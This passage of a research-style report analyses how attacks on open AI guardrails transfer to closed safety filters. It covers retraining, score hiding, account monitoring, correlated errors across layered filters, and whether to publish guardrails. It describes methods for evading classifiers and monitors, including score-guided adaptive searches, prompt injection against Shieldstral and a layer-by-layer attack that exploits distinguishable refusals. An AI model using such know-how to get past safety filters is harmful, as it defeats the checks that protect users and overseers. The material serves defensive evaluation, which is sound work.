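Private training data should remove errors that a filter picks up from public datasets. McKenzie and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it. Adding some private data to a downloaded guardrail may not be enough. The Aegis models, retrained from Llama Guard, still flagged most of the harmless prompts that researchers had designed to trigger the original.

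Collecting and labelling private data is expensive, but it can make a filter more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from a written policy, but they have to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

A private base model removes the errors that come from sharing a base with public guardrails. It also prevents an attacker from downloading most of the filter's layers and copying only the rest. McKenzie and colleagues also recommend using a private base, although their own attack transferred from Qwen filters to Gemma ones. Few companies have a private base model. A company that starts from an open model can choose one that no popular guardrail uses, but this helps only until an attacker works out which model it is.

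A company can also train a model to differ from public ones, as Wertheizer and colleagues did with five open chat models. They tried 1,900 attacks from 19 other models on each, and the success rates fell to between 0% and 1.1%. Training took 15 to 30 minutes on a single GPU and didn't make the models slower to run, but refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious rose by up to 7.7 percentage points. On a separate collection of harmful requests, the overall success rate fell from 5.3% to 2.7%.

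The method might not work as well on a guardrail. The training also encouraged refusals, which for a guardrail would mean flagging more messages. That would stop some transferred attacks even if the guardrail's errors still resembled those of public models, but it would also block more harmless messages.

### Retraining on known attacks

Retraining removes weaknesses that the operator has already found. Kanwat tested this on Shieldstral in October 2026 with prompt injections aimed at the guardrail itself. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate on items that Shieldstral normally flags from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, even though Kanwat had kept the tested variants and their wording out of the training data. The retraining took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card and barely changed how well the model separated harmful from harmless text.

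Kanwat then tested an adaptive attack, a search that used the retrained model's scores and was limited to 300 queries per item. It got 47 of 50 items past the model. In 34 of those 47 cases, the successful input was of a type that made up less than 2% of the attacks used in training. A simpler type of attack also worked on 26 of the 47. An attacker with full access to the weights succeeded on all 20 items tried.

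The figure of about 1% therefore applies to attacks that resemble those in the training data, and we can infer little from it about an attacker who keeps searching.

Retraining also didn't help Shieldstral catch more of the harmful items in an ordinary test sample. It still caught only about 47%. A version that Kanwat retrained on the correct labels caught 83% to 85%, but it flagged 13% to 15% of harmless items, up from about 6%. It also missed over 90% of the harmful text in one of the checks for new blind spots.

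The increase in false positives from retraining can differ between guardrails. On Llama Guard 3, retraining cut the attacks' success rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the model then flagged 22.5% of harmless items that looked like the attack, up from 2.4%.

### Hiding scores and layers

The search that beat the retrained Shieldstral used the model's scores. Kanwat also tried 684 ready-made variants on each of the same 50 items, without using the scores to choose the next one, and only 4 items got through. The two searches used different text, so the scores may not explain the whole difference. The result still supports withholding scores from customers, though they could then no longer set their own thresholds.

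McKenzie and colleagues' strongest attack worked through the defences one at a time, so the attacker had to know which one had blocked each request. They report that Claude Opus 4's responses revealed this, and that an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. They also found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the components separately.

They propose making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write them, and running every request through all the stages even after one flags it, so that response times don't reveal which stage it was. The provider then pays to generate answers that nobody sees, and users learn less about why a request failed. A system that switches to an older model when a classifier blocks a request, as Anthropic's Fable does, may reveal which layer acted if users can tell the two models apart.

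Neither measure removes errors that the closed filter shares with an open guardrail. Both reduce what an attacker can learn by querying the filter, which gives the attacker more reason to practise on an open model. They can still hinder an attacker who needs to query the target to choose between several candidate attacks. Uniform refusals would have prevented the filter-by-filter selection that McKenzie and colleagues used.

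### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring hinders direct search and extraction much more than pure transfer, which needs few queries. Monitoring also requires providers to store and review customers' messages, and may lead them to suspend researchers who are testing the filter in good faith.

Monitoring a classifier's overall scores is a poor substitute for monitoring accounts. Leong built a monitor that compares recent scores with those from normal traffic. In simulations, unusual inputs had to make up about 20% of the traffic before the monitor detected them 80% of the time. Successful attacks were even harder to detect, because an input that fools the classifier gets a normal-looking score. In a test with 22 such inputs, the monitor on the classifier under attack missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

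In Leong's test, mixing several kinds of harmless traffic, such as creative writing and code, also set off the monitor, raising the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### Why correlation matters more than the number of filters

Using several filters, so that one can catch what another misses, is a form of defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. Adding filters helps less if they miss the same inputs.

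Suppose two filters each miss 10% of an attacker's altered inputs, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of the inputs get past both. If they miss exactly the same inputs, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for the cases in between:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

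Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both miss rates are 10%, the share of attacks that get past both filters is 1% + 9% × ρ, or 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

More filters don't solve the problem. In the middle column of this table, half of each filter's misses come from a weakness that all the filters share, and the rest are independent:

| Number of filters, each missing 10% | No shared errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
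|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost none | 5.0% | 10% |

Ten filters that share half their errors let through five times as many inputs as two filters that share none. If an open guardrail also makes those shared errors, an attacker can use it to find inputs that get past all ten filters.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real filters miss the same things, using actions proposed by AI agents, including 560 that the filters should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of these judges was paired with a set of 174 fixed rules, which alone missed 13.4%, only 1.3% got past both, about what independent errors would produce.

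Yang converts such results into the number of independent filters that a combination is worth:

equivalent filters = ln(share missed by all) / ln(typical miss rate of one filter)

The two judges together are worth ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 filters. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, four judges together were worth 1.65 filters, while the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. Using judges from different companies brought no clear gain. An operator who buys a second AI classifier from another vendor may therefore get much less extra protection than its accuracy suggests.

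A new filter's accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds. Yang extended the fixed rules to cover cloud computing, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But for every group of three judges, the new rules caught nothing that all three had missed. Testing a new filter on inputs that the existing ones miss is more useful.

The attackers in Yang's study did not adapt to the rules, and someone who knows a fixed rule can usually write around it. The rules also missed 52.9% of a collection of cases they weren't designed for. The argument for combining two different kinds of filter is that an attacker then has to get a single input past both, and practising on an open guardrail helps with only one of them.

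Filters can share errors for reasons unrelated to their vendor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another script. If the input filter can't read it, the output filter probably can't either. Some harmful requests are also harder for any defence to stop. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, differences in request difficulty explained 71% of the average correlation between six defences, excluding the one strong guard model.

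The same experiment shows why an operator has to test the whole system. Separate tests of the six weaker defences suggested that an attacker would succeed on 47% of requests against all six combined, but the attacker succeeded on 57%. None of the four pairs of defences tested did better than the stronger defence in the pair used alone. The main model in the experiment was Vicuna 7B, from 2023.

All seven defences together, including the strong guard model, kept the attacker's success rate to about 2%. But they refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 8% for the main model without defences. The refusal rate predicted from separate tests was 60%.

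### A second classifier as an alarm

An operator can also run a second classifier without letting it block anything, and investigate when the two disagree. Leong tested this on 49 inputs that had fooled one classifier. Comparing that classifier's scores with Llama Guard's raised an alarm for 37 of them, and using the best of three alternatives to Llama Guard raised one for 46. When Leong added random text of the same length to the same prompts, the comparison with Llama Guard raised an alarm for only 6 of 49, so the alarm was responding to the attack and not just to strange text.

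The best alternative came from the same model family as the classifier under attack. This suggests that an alarm needn't have an unusual design, as long as the attacker hasn't optimised against it. The protection weakens once the attacker targets both classifiers, as in Leong's white-box test.

Leong set the alarm to flag about 5% of ordinary inputs, far too many for staff to review on a busy service. GPT-4o mini, a general chat model from 2024, was more practical because it flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts, but it adds the cost of another model call for each message.

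### Whether to publish a guardrail

A company that runs a closed filter may also want to publish a guardrail built in a similar way. McKenzie and colleagues advise against releasing a filter's components or closely related models, whether as open weights or through a moderation service. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the same risk applies to AI models in general, because attackers may use an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones. Such flaws are harder to find by querying the closed model, because its provider controls and monitors access.

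Supporters of openness can cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. Security engineers now warn more generally against relying on a hidden design, because outsiders can't help find its flaws and a determined attacker may find them anyway. Some results on closed filters support this warning. Azure Prompt Shield was easier to evade than two open detectors, and researchers have got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers using only their verdicts.

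A classifier's weights are more like the key than the design. A company can publish its architecture, training method and policy without revealing exactly which inputs get through, but someone with the weights can compute such inputs. This is a strong reason to keep the weights of a deployed filter private. It is a weaker reason not to publish a sibling model, because attacks computed on the sibling may not work on the closed filter. The transfer rate measures how often they do.

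The owner of a stolen key can also replace it with an unrelated one in seconds, but retraining a classifier takes longer and may leave many of the old errors in place.

Openness has already helped outsiders audit and repair a filter. Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. By October, Kanwat, an independent researcher, had measured a serious weakness in it, trained a partial fix and published the fix for anyone to install. If Shieldstral had been closed, only Mistral could have retrained it. But attackers can download the fix too, and attacks with white-box access to the repaired model still got past it.

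Open guardrails also protect services that can't afford to build their own. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a nonprofit that works on open safety tools. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST with $27 million so that smaller platforms wouldn't have to start from scratch. Without an open guardrail, a small forum may have no filter at all, and even a filter that a skilled attacker can evade stops a good deal of ordinary abuse.

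ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents the release as a resource that nobody can withdraw. This protects users if the publisher changes its mind, but it also means the publisher can't take the weights back from attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that checks before release matter even more for open-weight models.

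### The case of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The announcement calls it "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally" and names the internal tool Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* refers to "the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard", which suggests a closer relationship than a shared approach. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement or technical report whether the open models and the internal tool share a base model or training labels, which would affect how well attacks transfer.

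OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models' accuracy. In the first test, a model had to classify an item correctly under several policies at once. The other two rows are F1 scores.

| Test | Open model, 120b | Open model, 20b | Safety Reasoner | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | 46.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% | 43.2% |
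| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries | 79.3% | 79.9% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

As with a copied filter, similar accuracy doesn't mean similar errors, and OpenAI hasn't published how much the models' errors overlap.

Safety Reasoner is only part of OpenAI's defences. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the content it should review. OpenAI describes these classifiers as similar to the models behind its moderation endpoint. Outsiders can therefore practise attacks on models similar to those in both stages, because they have the full weights of a model related to Safety Reasoner and free access to the moderation endpoint's scores. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar these models are to the ones it uses internally. If an attack fools the small classifiers, Safety Reasoner may never review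 it.

OpenAI's published safety testing for the release looked at other risks. The company checked whether the guardrail would produce disallowed content if people used it as a chatbot. It also considered misuse in biology or cybersecurity, and decided that its earlier assessment of gpt-oss, the base model, still applied because it had trained the guardrail without extra data on either subject.

For that assessment, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in those fields, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It concluded that the retrained model stayed below its "High" risk threshold. It also found that existing open models already came close to the retrained model on most of the biology tests.

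These tests measure what the weights can produce. Neither the announcement nor the technical report discusses whether attacks developed on gpt-oss-safeguard would work on Safety Reasoner. OpenAI may have tested this privately, but outsiders have no measure of this risk to weigh against the benefits of the release.

There is evidence that the open model has weaknesses worth testing for in other models. In OpenAI's technical report, the smaller version passed 51.2% of a test of resisting planted instructions when used as a chatbot, compared with 63.9% for the base model of the same size. Kanwat tested it as a guardrail and found a type of prompt injection that made it miss all 113 items it normally flagged. If Safety Reasoner handles its input the same way, it could have the same weakness, and OpenAI could check with Kanwat's published benchmark.

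### Testing exposure before release

An operator testing its own filter should develop attacks on one open guardrail from each major model family, and on any that share the filter's base model, training data or policy. If the filter flags all 300 original inputs and none of the 300 altered versions gets through, the 95% upper confidence limit on the transfer rate is about 1%. With 30 inputs, the limit would be about 10%. These limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

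The operator should then run the same attacks on the complete system and record which inputs get past every layer. These inputs exploit errors that the layers share, so adding another similar filter won't stop them. The operator should repeat the test when the filter changes or someone publishes a new guardrail that resembles it.

Before publishing a guardrail, a company can develop attacks on it and test them against its own closed filter. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss suggests comparing the results with what existing open models already make possible. Suppose attacks developed on existing open guardrails get past the closed filter 8% of the time. If attacks developed on the new guardrail also succeed 8% of the time, publishing it gives attackers little. If they succeed 30% of the time, publishing it would give attackers a much better source model. About 50 inputs in each group would give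 an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

A bad result needn't stop the release. The company could first retrain the closed filter to be less like the new guardrail, or add a different kind of layer, and then repeat the test.

### Disclosure to vendors

Vendors have responded very differently to reports of weaknesses. Microsoft closed its case on Azure Prompt Shield about four months after Hackett and colleagues found the first problems. Proofpoint publicly disputed the seriousness of its leak but told customers how to prevent it. Kanwat reported the attack on Shieldstral and four other guardrails to their vendors in October 2026, and none had replied when the paper came out. Kanwat published without waiting for a fix because an informal description of the attack was already public.

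A provider that learns of a flaw in its closed filter can fix it for all customers at once. The publisher of an open guardrail can release a fix, but each operator has to install it, and some may never hear of it. Transfer makes fixing flaws harder, because a researcher who finds one in an open guardrail usually can't tell which closed filters use the same or similar weights. The operators of those filters have to watch for reports of flaws in open guardrails and test the attacks on their own systems.
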